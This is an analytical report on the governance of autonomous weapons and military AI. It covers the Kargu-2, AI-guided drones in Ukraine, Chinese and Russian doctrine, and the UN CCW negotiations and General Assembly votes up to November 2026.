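STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone attacks targets autonomously. According to The EurAsian Times, he told Nikkei Asia that an operator has to press a button and can cancel at any time before the strike. The company's marketing is less consistent. *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020), a product description published by sUAS News four months before the UN report, advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and onboard machine learning. STM's brochure *Tactical Mini UAV Systems* limits full autonomy to navigation and leaves the strike to the operator, "in line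 with the Man-in-the-Loop principle". Both descriptions could be true if "autonomous" in the first referred only to flight, but a buyer in 2020 could easily have understood it to cover the attack as well.

STM has since promoted a swarm version in which each drone can make its own decisions without a central command unit. STM says the system matches types of drone to categories of target, such as personnel or vehicles. This matching is not a decision to kill a particular person, and an operator may still give the final approval. But an operator supervising a large simultaneous attack would have little time for each target.

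The UN experts' firmest finding about the Kargu-2 was that Türkiye had broken the UN arms embargo by supplying the weapon. The embargo was binding and monitored by inspectors. It did not prevent the delivery, but it allowed outsiders to name the state responsible and the rule it had broken, which nobody could have done under the Political Declaration.

Türkiye does not appear to have published any conditions on how foreign buyers may use the Kargu's autonomous functions. An ordinary export licence may require the buyer to promise not to pass a weapon on, but that promise does not restrict how the buyer uses it. The first version of the Political Declaration, in February 2023, only asked states to discuss how its practices might apply to exports, as quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*.

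The market for the Kargu drone is growing. Yaylali's *STM secures first European export of Kargu and Alpagu loitering munitions* reports that a soldier operated a Kargu during a 2024 exercise in Azerbaijan and that STM has sold the drone to a European NATO state, which it did not name. The buyer will mount the drones on armoured vehicles. Without conditions from the seller, any limit on their use will depend on the buyer's own rules, which may be as detailed as Britain's or no more than NATO's six principles.

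### Ukraine: the last stretch of flight

Ukraine turned to cheap drones because it was short of tanks and artillery, and then to AI because Russian jamming cut the radio links the drones depended on. Typically, a pilot flies the drone until the target comes into view, then selects it. Software uses the camera image to steer the drone into the target, even if the link fails. The American directive would class such a drone as semi-autonomous.

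AI can also help a drone navigate and recognise targets under jamming, but in September 2026 it could not yet fully replace the operator (УНН, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, 2026). Use of AI guidance was still growing that October, which might make jamming less effective (LB.ua, *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо*, 2026). Ukraine also sends AI-enabled drones against supply lines behind the front (The Strategist, *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war*, 2026). Distinguishing military trucks from civilian ones matters more there than in a trench line that civilians have left.

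Recognition software can find a target before the person using it does. In an October 2026 report, Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, quoted an admirer of the technology as saying that the AI can detect a target a kilometre away and mark it with a little square when the user may not see it at all. A pilot who approves that square still makes the choice, but relies on the software to identify what is inside it, and so has less information than the word "choice" suggests.

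Ukrainian rules are stricter than this practice might suggest. The Ministry of Defence prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a human to verify targets in the final stages of interception, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) instead describes the rule as a ban on using AI in the final stage, which would rule out the self-steering drones Ukraine uses openly. Even the milder version is hard to apply when jamming has cut the video link, because the pilot would have to verify the target before the drone takes over and could not see a civilian who arrived afterwards.

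UNITED24 Media also reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. In June 2024 the Ministry of Digital Transformation wrote that it did not intend to propose any regulation of AI in defence, because the sector needed to innovate quickly.

### Buying faster than others can test

Ukraine's main public safeguard is part of its purchasing system. In April 2023 the government set up Brave1, an initiative that connects soldiers with technology companies. Goussac and Boulanin describe its online marketplace, where military units choose directly from more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones, ground robots and surveillance software. A company reportedly can't receive Brave1 funding or sell through the marketplace until its product passes a legal and ethical review, which is meant to show that the product complies with Ukrainian law,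 IHL and standards compatible with NATO's.

Few details of the review are public, and no known figures show how long it takes or how many products fail. It could be a real barrier, because a company whose product failed would lose access to a large group of buyers, or it could be a formality.

The Pentagon's Replicator programme, which drew on Ukraine's experience, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems in 18 to 24 months, and Britain allows up to three years for a digital programme. Both countries consider these timelines fast. In Ukraine, however, an advantage from AI can disappear within months as the Russians find a countermeasure, so reviewers who took a year might approve a drone that no longer worked.

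Ukraine therefore does some of its testing at the front, and Brave1 exists partly to arrange it. In these tests, people quickly notice when a drone misses, but they are less likely to notice when it hits the wrong person, especially if the link was down and there is no video. Frequent software updates make this harder, because it is unclear whether Brave1's reviewers recheck a product after each one.

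In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist about a trial two years earlier near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut. He said ten drones cut their communications and searched an area with no human able to watch or intervene. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. By his account, operators later flew other drones over the area and found that the swarm had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. His statements are the only evidence of the trial, and Kyiv has not confirmed them.

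If the account is true, the test raises a legal problem even if no civilians were nearby. Forces may not attack soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a drone set to kill everything it sees makes no exception for them. Human operators can make that exception when they control the machines remotely. According to The Decoder, Russian soldiers surrendered in 2026 when Ukraine captured their position using only drones and ground robots. The Decoder stresses that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous".

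Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. He also thinks that a country fighting for its existence will use whatever means it has. The surrender is one reason to think he underrates operators, since people who can see a battlefield may notice things the software was not designed to look for. His objection applies better to the Israeli officers, who reportedly saw little more than a name and a sex.

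### Did anyone break a promise?

Israel had endorsed few principles from which its practice could diverge. Its closest thing to a promise is the army's assurance that humans make the decisions. If Abraham's sources are right, the army kept human approval as a formal step but removed most of the checking, much like the decoupling Meyer and Rowan would expect.

The fighting in Libya took place in 2020, before NATO had any AI principles and three years before the Political Declaration, so Türkiye's later conduct is a fairer test of the charge against it. There is little evidence about that conduct. Endorsing the Declaration "also entails work" to make the armed forces adopt its measures, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Türkiye does not appear to have published an account of that work, which could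 reflect decoupling or ordinary military secrecy.

Ukraine is the clearest case on paper because it bans fully autonomous operation, a rule specific enough that a violation can be identified. The reported test would have violated the ban if the ban was already in force in mid-2024. UNITED24 Media describes the rules as they stood in 2026, so the ministry may have adopted them after the test.

A defender of all three states could argue that they broke no promise, because the international principles never forbade these systems. The wording of the principles mostly supports this. Their conditions are well-defined uses, testing, training and human responsibility. A Ukrainian drone that follows a tank its pilot has selected can meet all these conditions, and so can a Kargu-2 with an operator who can cancel the attack. Even Lavender had a defined use, a measured error rate and an officer who approved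 each name.

NATO's principles and the Political Declaration both call for an off switch, but nobody could have switched off the ten drones near Chasiv Yar once they had cut their links. States accept the same loss of control in the last seconds of a missile's flight, but by then someone has already chosen the missile's target, whereas these drones were still searching for one. If Israel had endorsed the Declaration, its measure on automation bias would also be relevant to Lavender, although a state could satisfy that measure with a training course and keep the 20-second approvals.

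If the defence is otherwise correct, it damages the principles, because a government could endorse them and keep its word whether it checked each target for an hour or for 20 seconds. Vaguer promises are safer for the governments that make them. Ukraine wrote a rule that the use of a single drone could break, which exposes it to a charge of hypocrisy that Israel largely avoided by promising less.

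## Chinese and Russian positions, and Pakistan, Belarus and Kazakhstan

Ukraine exposed itself to criticism by writing a rule that a single drone could violate. China, by contrast, has proposed a ban that would cover hardly any existing weapons, and Russia opposes any new rules on autonomous weapons. Their partners have not all followed their positions. Belarus has voted with Russia, but Pakistan, which buys most of its imported weapons from China, has sought a ban for more than a decade. Kazakhstan, a treaty ally of Russia, has co-sponsored a draft binding protocol.

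### China's general principles

China set out its general position in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), which it submitted to a CCW review conference that December. It called on states to keep weapons under human control, try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time, train operators and hold humans ultimately responsible. Most of this is similar to the Pentagon's 2020 principles, but China did not mention bias or ask for records that would let anyone audit how a system works.

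China also made demands about relations between states, which the Pentagon's principles do not cover. It said major countries should not seek "absolute military advantage" through AI or use it to pursue hegemony. It also said they should stop "overstretching the notion of national security" to restrict technology, a complaint that fits American limits on sales to Chinese companies. India makes a similar demand because it has faced export restrictions itself.

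The Chinese paper is more useful to a diplomat writing a speech than to a foreign defence ministry, which would find little in it to put into practice. China asked for "tiered and categorized regulation", presumably meaning stricter rules for riskier systems, but did not describe the tiers. It addressed its advice to countries in general and did not name any office in its own armed forces that applies it. The Pentagon, by contrast, published its principles alongside a review procedure and a software toolkit that Japanese engineers could use.

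### Five features that a banned weapon must combine

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should ban, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It lists five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon and suggests a legal ban on weapons that have all five. The table applies these characteristics to the radar-hunting drone from the earlier example and to the ten drones that a Ukrainian developer says his team tested near Chasiv Yar.

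| Feature | Meaning | Radar-hunting drone | Drones near Chasiv Yar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control during the whole task | Arguable, because a commander sets its limits | Yes, once they cut their links |
| No termination | Nobody can stop it after it starts | No, if its operator can recall it | Yes, while the links were down |
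| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, settings and targets | No, it attacks one type of radar | Arguable, because it attacked whatever it detected |
| Evolution | It learns on its own and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No | None reported |

The Ukrainian test is the most extreme use of autonomy described so far. The Chinese ban would not have covered it, because the ban's fifth feature is the ability to learn new abilities on its own, and nobody has suggested that the drones did this. An anti-personnel mine also lacks this feature, although it kills whoever steps on it and nobody can call it back.

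The fourth and fifth conditions make the class especially small. The fourth requires a weapon to be indiscriminate. IHL already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so any weapon that met this condition would be unlawful without a new treaty. It would also threaten the army that launched it. The fifth condition, that a weapon exceed human expectations, is stranger. Engineers expect a weapon to have the abilities they deliberately give it, so only a weapon that surprised its makers could meet this condition, and an inspector could hardly establish that beforehand.

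The Chinese text describes the characteristics, in slightly different words, as "including but not limited to" the five, so other features might also count. However, the proposal for a ban refers to weapons with all five, and the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* also reads the criteria as cumulative.

Chinese diplomats dispute that the definition is narrow. Researchers quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post, found the threshold "extremely high", but Chinese delegates told them that weapons without any human oversight could soon exist, especially in the United States. On that view, a ban would be timely. China's model is the 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers, in which states banned a narrow class of weapon before armies had fielded it widely. That ban has been useful even though it allows lasers for other purposes. But it covers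 lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, which inspectors can recognise. Autonomous weapons that meet China's definition would be harder to identify, and China acknowledged part of this difficulty when it asked for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution.

China's standard for acceptable weapons is much stricter. These weapons must always be under human control, comply with IHL and allow people to suspend them at any time. Taken literally, "at any time" would rule out any drone that keeps searching for targets after jamming cuts its link. Such a drone is therefore neither acceptable nor unacceptable, and the working paper has no rule for it. This gap matters because armies have reason to want a selective, reliable weapon that works without a link, while few would want one that meets all five conditions for an unacceptable weapon.

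China also let each country decide how to regulate acceptable weapons. A Chinese general could decide that a drone counts as suspendable because its operators can send a recall signal, even though the drone may never receive it, and no outsider would have the right to object.

The working paper covers only platforms that carry a lethal payload, so it also leaves out decision-support software such as Israel's Lavender. China argued that autonomy in a reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern because it is not part of the "killing chain", but two paragraphs later it listed observation as a link in that chain. The later description is better, since a reconnaissance drone that mistakes a bus for an army truck can cause a strike on the bus.

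### Russia's case against new law

Russia's argument has changed little in eight years. The Russian Federation (2018) told the CCW expert group that states should not classify existing highly automated systems as lethal autonomous weapons, arguing that automation helps these systems to be selective and so to comply with the law. In 2021 it called existing legal regulation "sufficient" and said IHL needed no changes to deal with highly autonomous weapons.

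The argument against a new treaty is that IHL already applies to every weapon and places its duties on people, not machines. The official who assigns a weapon its mission and orders its use remains responsible for the result. Article 36, which binds both Russia and China, already requires a legal review of new weapons. AI may also make fewer mistakes than a tired or frightened soldier. If these claims are right, no new treaty is needed.

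Treaty supporters dispute the last step. According to Jurist, a legal news site, most governments at the CCW conference in November 2026 held that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. In the earlier example of the bus beside the radar, Russia could name the official accountable for the passengers' deaths even if no one had weighed their lives before the attack. The two sides disagree about whether the law requires a human judgment on each attack or allows one earlier judgment to cover them all. Existing treaties do not explicitly settle this, which weakens Russia's claim that they are already clear enough.

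Russia also defines lethal autonomous weapons very narrowly. In a 2024 submission to the UN, it described such a weapon as a fully autonomous uncrewed device "other than ordnance" that carries out missions "without any involvement of the operator". The exclusion of ordnance could remove loitering munitions such as the Kargu-2 or Russia's own Lancet. If programming a device's mission counts as involvement, the definition covers almost no weapons.

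For the weapons that remain, Russia accepts human control as an important limit but says that states can ensure it "by means other than direct control". It lists eight means, including the ability to intervene, operator training, supervision of production, greater reliability, disposal of old parts, and limits on targets, time and area. A drone could meet several of these conditions even if nobody watched it attack. Russia also wants either a human operator or an "upper-level control system" to be able to switch a system off. It does not define the second term, which could mean a headquarters staffed by officers or another computer.

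This list is close to Australia's nine-stage "system of control". Both governments' armed forces already control weapons in this way, and both governments wanted to avoid a rule requiring a human decision at the moment of attack, so the resemblance does not mean that either copied the other.

Russia's other recurring phrase is a "reasonable balance between humanitarian concerns and the legitimate defense interests of States". It wants the CCW expert group to strike this balance by consensus. Under IHL, a commander strikes such a balance when judging whether a particular attack is proportionate, but Russia applies the idea to whether states should write rules at all. The consensus rule lets Russia block any proposal it considers unbalanced. Russia used the same argument at the November conference.

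### A rejection of "responsible" AI

Russia has declined to endorse other countries' principles and also objects to the concept of "responsible" AI use. In a June 2026 paper, the Russian Federation (2026) argued that "responsible application" is not a category of international law and that nobody has established who decides whether a state's use of AI is responsible. Russia said the concept gives the countries that wrote the standards "complete freedom of action" while holding back others. It also called the REAIM summits destructive and opposed bringing ethics or human rights law into the discussion.

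Part of this objection is fair, since the American texts leave each government to interpret terms such as "appropriate" for itself. But Russia's alternative would give outsiders even less to check, because each state would choose its own forms of human control, keep the results of its weapons reviews private, and exchange information only voluntarily.

Russia is also inconsistent about technical standards. It considers discussion of "reliability, explainability and traceability" inappropriate, calling these concepts subjective and non-legal. In the same paper, it praises AI for its reliability and recommends making systems more reliable to keep them under human control. Russia probably accepts reliability as a goal for its own engineers but not as a standard by which other states could judge its weapons.

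In its 2025 submission, Russia told the UN that it had adopted a "Concept" in 2022 for how its armed forces develop and use weapons with AI. The text does not appear to be public. In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Gerald Mako describes it as internal guidance on human accountability. Russian officers may have to obey it, but without the wording, outsiders cannot tell whether it forbids anything or hold Russia to it.

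Mako compares Russia's claims with its conduct in Ukraine. Some Russian drones trail a fibre-optic cable, so the operator keeps control despite jamming and can abort an attack. In Geneva, Russia recommends this kind of timely intervention. Mako writes that Russian operators have nevertheless used such drones to hunt civilians. By his figures, short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120 per cent more casualties than the year before.

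These figures do not separate AI-guided drones from those a person steers throughout, so they can't show whether AI made the war more or less lawful. They do show that Russia's argument depends on operators and commanders who want to obey the law. They also pose a problem for treaty supporters, because even complete human control does not protect civilians from an operator who means to attack them.

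### Two doctrines that conflict

China and Russia both defend the CCW as the place to discuss autonomous weapons, want each state to decide how to regulate its own systems, and oppose limits on access to technology. In November 2025, China called the CCW's role "irreplaceable" (China, 2025). Chinese papers also refer to a balance between "legitimate defense development and humanitarian concerns", which closely resembles Russian wording. Russia was using its version by 2018, three years before the first of these papers. But the resemblance is weak evidence that China copied Russia, because China could have taken the idea from the guiding principles that the CCW expert group agreed on in 2019, which refer to a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations.

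China and Russia disagree on the main question. China wants to divide weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones and ban the unacceptable ones. Russia warns against dividing weapons into "bad" and "good", which would rule out China's method. China also speaks readily of ethics and responsible use, while Russia rejects this vocabulary and the REAIM summits. China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented a paper on AI ethics to a CCW meeting in November 2022 (Xinhua, 2022), and China endorsed the first REAIM text.

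China's method is closer to a 2022 proposal by seven European states, including France and the Netherlands, to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate the rest. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* observed at the time that China and these states still differed over what belonged in each category. Russia is closer to the United States in its trust in existing law. Mako groups the two as "traditionalists", though the United States did not take its position from Russia; states with advanced weapons tend to dislike treaties that would limit them.

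### Who follows?

Similar positions are therefore poor evidence that one government adopted them from another. Better evidence would be an explicit citation, a distinctive phrase or a change of policy soon after the original appeared. A ministry that assessed weapons by China's five features, or accepted control "by means other than direct control", would very probably have borrowed the wording, while references to balance or compliance with IHL could have come from almost any source.

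| State | Tie to China or Russia | Position on binding rules | Endorsed the 2026 REAIM text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | Military ally of Russia | Has voted with Russia | No |
| Pakistan | Major buyer of Chinese arms | Supported a ban by 2014 | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | Treaty ally of Russia | Co-sponsored a draft protocol in 2023 | No |

Belarus best fits the idea of a follower. It depends on Russia for its security and hosts Russian forces and nuclear weapons, so it has strong reasons to support Moscow at the UN whatever its officials think about drones. But its vote against the General Assembly's 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons doesn't prove that it was following Russia, since India also voted against the resolution for reasons of its own. Nor is the vote evidence of what instructions Belarusian officers receive. Russia might have shared its 2022 Concept with them privately, in which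 case Belarus could have adopted it without any public record.

Pakistan's position is older than the Chinese papers. The Verge's *Only five countries actually want to ban killer robots* lists Pakistan, Cuba, Egypt, Ecuador and the Vatican as the only states backing a ban on killer robots at the UN in 2014. China published its five features in 2022. Pakistan has since endorsed the REAIM texts of 2024 and 2026, and China endorsed neither. If Chinese arms sales had given Beijing control over Pakistan's diplomacy on this subject, Pakistan probably would not have endorsed those texts.

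Pakistan's own circumstances better explain its support for a binding ban. By 2014 it had experienced a decade of American drone strikes on its territory, and it faces a larger and richer rival in India. A ban would limit an arms race that Pakistan might lose. While India opposes a ban, Pakistan can also gain credit for restraint by supporting one, without giving up any weapons. The policy may still be sincere, but it would be tested only if India accepted a treaty or Pakistan cancelled a weapon without one.

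Kazakhstan departs furthest from its ally, Russia. In a working paper, Kazakhstan and 22 others asked the expert group to acknowledge the "centrality of the human element in the use of force" (Argentina and others, 2022). They added that autonomous weapons raise important challenges for human control and judgement. Russia later told the UN that concepts such as "context-appropriate human control and judgement" only politicise the discussion. In 2023 Kazakhstan co-sponsored a draft sixth protocol to the CCW, which would bind the states that joined it. Russia considers such a protocol unnecessary.

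Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s and has made disarmament part of its diplomatic identity. Acharya would expect such a state to connect new rules on weapons to beliefs it already holds. Kazakhstan also lies between Russia and China, and binding rules would restrain both neighbours more than Kazakhstan. It may be absent from the 2026 REAIM list out of deference to Russia, or because it prefers binding UN rules and saw little value in another voluntary text.

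The diplomatic record does not show whether any defence ministry has copied Chinese or Russian wording into its internal rules. It does show that close military ties have not been enough to make Pakistan or Kazakhstan adopt their partner's position. The content of the two doctrines may also limit copying. China offers general principles and a ban on weapons that hardly exist. Russia mainly offers reasons for rejecting rules proposed by others, so a ministry that agrees with it does not need to write an ethics code.

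### What may arrive with the weapons

Arms sales could spread Chinese and Russian practice more effectively than either government's papers. The buyer of an armed drone also acquires the manufacturer's decisions about whether the drone may attack after losing contact, which objects its software recognises, whether the operator can cancel a strike and what the system records. Unless the buyer negotiates changes, those decisions shape how its forces fight.

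Suppose Pakistan bought a Chinese loitering munition that kept no record of why it selected a target. After a mistaken strike, Pakistani investigators could not produce the audit trail that the 2026 REAIM text recommends, even if their ministry had endorsed the text in good faith. Pakistan has also not ratified Additional Protocol I, so the protocol's Article 36 does not oblige it to review the weapon before using it. But if Chinese manufacturers followed their government's stated standard, the munition would come with a way to suspend it at any time.

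Neither government attaches clear conditions to such sales in its papers. China asked states to reduce the risks of proliferation but did not say what a seller should demand of a buyer. Russia wants to keep these weapons from non-state groups that might use them illegally, but also warns against "discriminatory export control mechanisms". A buyer may prefer a supplier that sets few conditions, particularly if other sellers insist on inspections or limits on use.

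A sale without conditions does not export a doctrine, because the buyer can still write stricter rules. Pakistan could require its officers to approve every target even if the drone can strike without approval. Adding record-keeping or a recall link after delivery would be harder, because this might require the manufacturer's source code. Türkiye's customers face the same problem with the Kargu-2, as do American allies that buy software they cannot inspect. A buyer has the best chance of getting such features before it signs the contract, when the seller still wants the order.

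## How middle powers act in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

A country buying weapons can negotiate limits with one manufacturer but would need a treaty to bind them all. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 they could not agree to start negotiating a binding text, although most participants wanted to. Three weeks earlier, 163 states had voted at the UN in New York for a resolution urging that these negotiations begin. Most American allies have not joined the United States in voting against such resolutions, but few have led the push for a treaty.

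### Why one state can stop the talks

The CCW is a framework to which states add a protocol for each type of weapon. It has 128 parties and five protocols, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. By May 2026, 111 states had joined the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a mandate, a report or even an agenda. The rule keeps the states that build the weapons in the talks, and a text they all accept is more likely to affect what they do. The United States and Russia, which each have this veto, both value the forum. In the debate recorded in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), the American delegate called the CCW "uniquely appropriate" for the subject, and the Russian delegate called its expert group "the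 only and best forum".

The talks began modestly. In 2013 the parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts, and experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The formal Group of Governmental Experts followed, and in 2019 it agreed on eleven guiding principles:

- Four concern law and responsibility. IHL applies fully to these weapons, humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, people and machines should interact in ways that keep their use lawful, and a responsible chain of human command must be accountable.
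- Three concern development. States should review new weapons legally, protect them from hackers and terrorists, and assess risks during design.
- Four concern the debate itself. States should consider whether the technology could help forces obey the law, avoid describing machines as if they were people, and leave peaceful uses alone. They should also treat the CCW as an appropriate place for the subject.

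None of the eleven guiding principles bans a weapon or specifies how much control a person must have, which helps explain why every government could accept them. Governments can also cite them to oppose further rules. When Russia voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, its delegate cited the principles as confirmation that the subject belonged in the CCW.

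### Two drafts of 2023

In March 2023 the United States submitted draft articles on autonomous weapons together with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea. A group of mostly Latin American states that also included Kazakhstan and the Philippines proposed a draft sixth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

The American-led draft would forbid autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians and others that forces could never use lawfully, all of which IHL already prohibits. It also lists measures that help forces comply with existing law, such as limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an attack. That November, the American delegate told the General Assembly's committee that the draft's purpose was to clarify how the law applies. She called the draft "the best vehicle for progress" but said the time was not right to negotiate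 a binding instrument. A government could therefore sponsor the draft without promising to be bound by it.

The draft protocol would legally require its members to keep meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. A weapon without such control would be illegal even if it hit only military targets.

The radar-hunting drone from earlier sections illustrates how the two drafts differ. Under the American-led articles, its two-hour limit and single type of target would count in its favour, and a commander could probably use it. Under the protocol, its legality depends on what "meaningful" requires. If someone has to assess each radar before the drone attacks, the drone would be illegal. If setting the limits and launching it is enough, the protocol would allow it too. In that case, the main difference between the drafts would be that the protocol's members would find it harder to reverse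 their commitments.

Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea helped write the main alternative to a treaty. Signing a joint draft gave them some say over its wording, but it also meant supporting an approach that left existing US policy largely unchanged.

France and Germany took a position between the two camps when they joined the 2022 European proposal to ban autonomous weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulate the rest. Britain is harder to place because it uses the phrase "meaningful human control" at home, as the protocol's sponsors do, but co-sponsored the American-led articles abroad.

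### What the expert group could agree on

Later in 2023 the CCW's parties gave the expert group three years to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. This was the group's first three-year mandate, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands in Geneva. The parties hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group. In March 2026 he said progress was urgently needed, according to Le Poidevin (2026), reporting for Reuters. The group adopted its report on 4 September.

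A chair from a middle power can draft compromises but cannot overrule an objection. The GGE on LAWS worked on the understanding, stated in its *Rolling text* (2025), that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a state could withhold agreement on one paragraph to get another changed.

The September report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention, and that may cause death. It leaves out cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing. This excludes much of the military AI already in use. A Ukrainian pilot who selects a tank and lets software steer the drone into it has chosen both the target and the timing. Israeli officers who approved a name from Lavender's list had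 also chosen a target, however brief their review. The ten drones near Chasiv Yar would fit the description if the developer's account of them is right.

The report recommends that states keep the weapons it covers under responsible human command and control, and limit the types of target and the scale, duration and area of an operation. It also recommends that states be able to stop or disable a weapon "where possible", and guard against biased data and automation bias. In a war with heavy jamming, a developer could argue that stopping its drones was not possible because no recall signal would have reached them.

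The report's measures are much closer to the American-led articles than to the draft protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross complained that the group had mostly restated general principles of international humanitarian law and had failed to agree on what to prohibit or restrict. It wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour users cannot predict. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that the second ban had wide support but was not included in the final text.

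### Who voted for what in New York

The General Assembly includes states outside the CCW and decides by majority, so no single state can block its resolutions. But those resolutions cannot oblige a government to give up a weapon.

The Assembly votes first in its disarmament committee, the First Committee, and again in full session a few weeks later. Published summaries usually list the states that opposed a text or abstained, but not those that voted for it. In the table, "for or absent" means that a state is on neither list. "Not against" means that a state is not listed as an opponent, but the summary leaves out some or all of the abstainers. Totals are in the order for, against, abstained.

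| State | Autonomous weapons, Nov 2023, committee (164–5–8) | Autonomous weapons, Dec 2024, Assembly (166–3–15) | Autonomous weapons, Dec 2025, Assembly (164–6–7) | Autonomous weapons, Oct 2026, committee (163–5–9) | Military AI, Dec 2025, Assembly (167–5–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | For | Not against | Against | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Against | Against |
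| China | Abstained | Not against | Abstained | Abstained | For or absent |
| Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea | For or absent | Not against | For or absent: **parted from Washington** | Not against: **parted from Washington** | For or absent: **parted from Washington** |
| Türkiye | Abstained | Not against | Abstained: **parted from Washington** | Not against: **parted from Washington** | For or absent: **parted from Washington** |
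| Israel | Abstained | Not against | Against | Against | Against |
| India | Against | Not against | For or absent | Not against | For or absent |
| Belarus | Against | Against | Against | Against | Abstained |
| Kazakhstan | For or absent | Not against | For (sponsor) | Not against | For or absent |
| Pakistan, Singapore, Ukraine | For or absent | Not against | For or absent | Not against | For or absent |

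The opponents' names come from the UN's *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), its summaries of the 2024 and 2025 sessions, and Nihon Jiji Shimbun for 2026.

Small changes in the totals mean little. The forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* pointed out that five states that had not voted in committee in 2024, including Botswana and Grenada, voted yes in the full Assembly, which raised the total from 161 to 166. The fairest comparison is between committee votes, where support went from 164 in 2023 to 161 in 2024, then to 156, and then back up to 163.

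Support held up while the texts became more demanding. In 2023 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In 2024 it arranged talks in New York that were open to all UN members for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). In 2025 it called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 text urged them to move on to negotiations.

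In 2023 the American delegate was "pleased to support" the resolution, but by 2025 the United States opposed it. The stronger text might explain part of the change. But in 2025 the United States also opposed a much milder resolution on military AI, which followed up resolution 79/239 of December 2024 and only convened informal exchanges in Geneva. Those exchanges became the three-day meeting of June 2026. A government worried mainly about a treaty had little reason to vote against a discussion. The vote fits better with the administration's wider reluctance to accept international texts on military AI, which it also showed at the 2026 REAIM summit.

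Of the American partners covered here, only Israel voted with Washington in 2025. Türkiye abstained on autonomous weapons, as did Poland, which had co-sponsored the American-led draft articles two years earlier. The other co-sponsors neither opposed nor abstained. They may not all have voted yes, since sixteen UN members did not vote, but Washington failed to win the votes of most of its co-sponsors.

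Belarus and India, both neighbours of great powers, also varied their votes. Belarus joined Russia in opposing every autonomous weapons resolution, but abstained on military AI when Russia voted no. India opposed the 2023 autonomous weapons resolution but not the later ones. It had launched its ETAI framework weeks before the 2024 committee vote, but the framework has no rule on autonomy, so the timing is probably a coincidence.

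### The conference of November 2026

The expert group's mandate ran out at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November under a Swiss president, Julien Thöni. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the expert group's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates in a video message to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

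Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the fastest timetable. In a paper of 13 November, they called for a new protocol within a year and argued that states should settle their remaining disagreements during negotiations instead of repeating the debate. All except Panama are also original sponsors of the UN General Assembly draft resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Belgium belongs to NATO and New Zealand to the Five Eyes, so close security ties with Washington do not rule out this position. Britain, France and Germany did not sign the paper.

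The United States submitted a paper on 4 November in favour of a non-binding text. It argued that such a text would be easier to revise as technology and military practice changed, and that governments could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians when forces used them properly.

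| | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven-state bloc | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal with majority support | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
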